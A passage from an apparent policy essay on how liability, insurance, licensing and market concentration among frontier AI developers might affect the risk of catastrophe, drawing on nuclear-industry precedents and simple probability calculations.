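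All reactor owners, including the owner of the damaged reactor, pay the same amount per reactor into the shared fund. If an accident caused $90 billion of damage, a company with one reactor would pay at most $165.9 million, or about 0.2 per cent, over roughly seven years. A company with 20 reactors would pay at most $3.3 billion, or just under 4 per cent. Consolidation therefore raises the share of the harm that an owner takes into account, but that share remains very small.

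Reactor owners have another reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy their own plant. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up was expected to cost $1 billion. A catastrophe caused by an AI developer's model might leave the developer's data centres undamaged.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, and supporters reply that it guarantees victims quick payment. The way the scheme divides the cost may matter as much as the cap. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled how soon an owner would install safety systems that regulators had required without a deadline:

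| Payment per reactor after an accident | Discount for installing the systems | Time until installation |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | none | 3.8 years |
| $65 million | none | 3.6 years |
| $65 million | 30% | 1.7 years |

Making the payment thirteen times as large brought installation forward by less than three months, while the discount brought it forward by almost two years. These figures come from a model with assumed accident risks, not from observed behaviour. The law still charges every owner equally. Private insurance premiums depend on a plant's safety, but they average only about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, roughly what a reactor can lose in one day of shutdown.

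### Liability and insurance for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been negligent, and would have to carry insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later article by Trout, works out the details. The requirement would apply only to a few frontier developers and to specified catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more each. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The government would encourage them to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, it would require insurance companies to form a pool. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, which could gain from such a rule.

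Insurance could pay for only a tiny part of the largest harms. The article estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and concludes that insurance would help mainly in another way. An insurer gains nothing when one customer beats another to a new model, so it could require the same precautions from all of them and fund safety research that they share.

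This would concentrate the insurance market and leave several AI developers competing. Competing insurers have less reason than a monopoly insurer to prevent accidents, because a rival can win over a customer after they have paid to make it safer. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells reactor liability cover, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. However, under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the industry's safety standards low so that its customers can meet them more easily.

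Compulsory insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to prevent accidents. In one of Shavell's examples, a utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can observe how well the utility trains its staff and sets the premium accordingly, the utility has reason to train them well. If the insurer cannot observe the training, the utility may train them less than it would have without insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. Third-party evaluators working inside AI companies could give an insurer some of the information it would need to set premiums this way.

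*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers price risks reasonably well when they know what could go wrong but not how often, and badly when they have not imagined the event, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the ability to assess a loss's probability and severity among the criteria for insuring it, and AI catastrophes hardly meet this criterion. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose them money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could raise more money than insurers have, but investors would still need an estimate of the risk.

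For harm that no private insurer can cover, Trout (2024) proposes the government as insurer of last resort. The government could charge developers in advance, which would avoid the judgment-proof problem because a company would pay for the risk while it still had money. If a developer had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, and halving the risk would save it $5 billion a year. But the government would have to measure the risk well enough to lower the premium when the risk fell, because a flat fee would not encourage care.

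A simpler rule would let only companies with large assets build frontier models. Shavell (2005) warns that minimum asset requirements keep out some firms that should be allowed to operate. In AI, such a rule would also make the market more concentrated.

### Fewer developers and fewer chances

Even if concentration did not change how careful each developer was, it would leave fewer companies that could cause a catastrophe. If n developers each have an independent probability p of causing one, the probability that at least one does is

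1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five developers each carry an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. A single developer is therefore safer than the five only if its risk is below 9.6 per cent. The next table gives the same limit for smaller reductions in the number of developers.

| Developers left | Highest risk each could have without raising the total |
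|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 9.6% |

A lone developer could therefore be almost five times as dangerous as each of the five companies without raising the total risk. But this calculation assigns each company one chance of disaster, however many research programmes it runs. If a merged company keeps all five programmes and each is as risky as before, the total risk is still 9.6 per cent.

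The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. Suppose half of each developer's 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw that they all share. The total risk from five developers is then 5.9 per cent, and replacing them with a single developer reduces it only if that developer's risk is lower than 5.9 per cent. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, the total would be 2 per cent with either five developers or one, so merging them would not reduce it.

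When more organisations run copies of a model, there are more chances of a catastrophe, even if the number of developers stays the same. If 20 organisations run copies of one company's model, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent. Five developers with an independent 2 per cent risk each would create about the same total risk.

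Having more developers can also produce more warnings. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance every year of a minor accident that exposes a flaw they all share. The yearly chance of a warning is then 10 per cent with one developer and 41 per cent with five. The others can then fix the flaw, provided the company reports its accident and the first accident is not the catastrophe itself.

The same numbers apply to errors of judgement. If each of five well-meaning developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one will release it is 41 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. A lone developer would make the mistake less often, but would have no competitor to point it out.

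### How the number of developers falls

Two markets with the same number of developers can differ in safety because of how they became concentrated. A merger combines the companies' staff and computing power and gives the new company more to lose. Depending on who merges, the merger may give one developer a secure lead or make the contest closer.

Licensing could limit the number of developers and make each one more careful. Like the banks that Keeley studied, developers with a valuable licence would not want to lose it. An AI regulator could withdraw a licence for carelessness before any catastrophe, so the threat would not depend on whether the company could pay for the harm. With only two licence holders, though, a regulator might hesitate to close one.

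The threat of market exit may reduce safety even before any developer exits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms at risk of exit mainly because of low profits take even less care than they would from the judgment-proof problem alone, while firms at risk mainly because of liability may take too much. A developer running out of money may therefore cut safety work to survive. If it closes anyway, its staff and chips may help the remaining companies develop AI faster.

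A state project would have less need to make a profit, but it might also escape liability. The US Department of Energy promises to pay the full liability of contractors that run its nuclear facilities, so taxpayers would bear the cost of an accident. The department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees who knowingly break them can face criminal charges. Those penalties depend on the government enforcing rules against its own project. If private developers also continue, a state project adds a competitor, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat cautious public entry as a different policy from consolidation.

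None of these routes necessarily removes rivals abroad. Suppose five American and three foreign developers each have an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 14.9 per cent. If the Americans merge into one company with the same 2 per cent risk, the combined risk falls to 7.8 per cent. But if the three foreign developers hurry in response and their risk doubles to 4 per cent each, the combined risk rises to 13.3 per cent, which removes most of the merger's benefit.

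### Which findings survive

The best argument for applying the findings to AI is that they mostly concern incentives, which do not depend on what a company makes. AI developers have customers, investors and competitors, and some have already made their safety promises conditional on what rivals do. A catastrophe might also begin with the kind of failure that causes smaller accidents, such as poor monitoring. In that case, evidence about reactor malfunctions or software flaws would be a fair guide to the larger danger.

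The best argument against applying these findings to catastrophic harm from AI is that protecting against common accidents may not protect against a rare catastrophe, and may even divert money from preventing one. Some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test measured. Competition could similarly lead developers to make AI models more reliable in daily use while neglecting work on preventing loss of control. Also, none of the industries studied had both a possible harm larger than any company's value and a prize that might permanently end the competition.

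If this objection is right, the sizes of the estimated effects do not carry over to catastrophic harm from AI. For example, the fall in heart-attack deaths at English hospitals cannot be used to calculate how much safer an extra AI developer would make the world. Concern for reputation is also weak protection against a catastrophe, because there might be no future sales left to lose.

Other findings carry over as long as AI companies respond to money, which both arguments accept. Companies have neglected hazards when the harm fell on others, whether they had many competitors or few. Inspectors have become more lenient when the people they inspect could choose a different inspector. Rewards for safety have worked only where someone could observe how safe a company was. The conclusion that racing makes developers reckless depends on the further assumption that being first brings a lasting advantage,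 which no AI developer has yet had.
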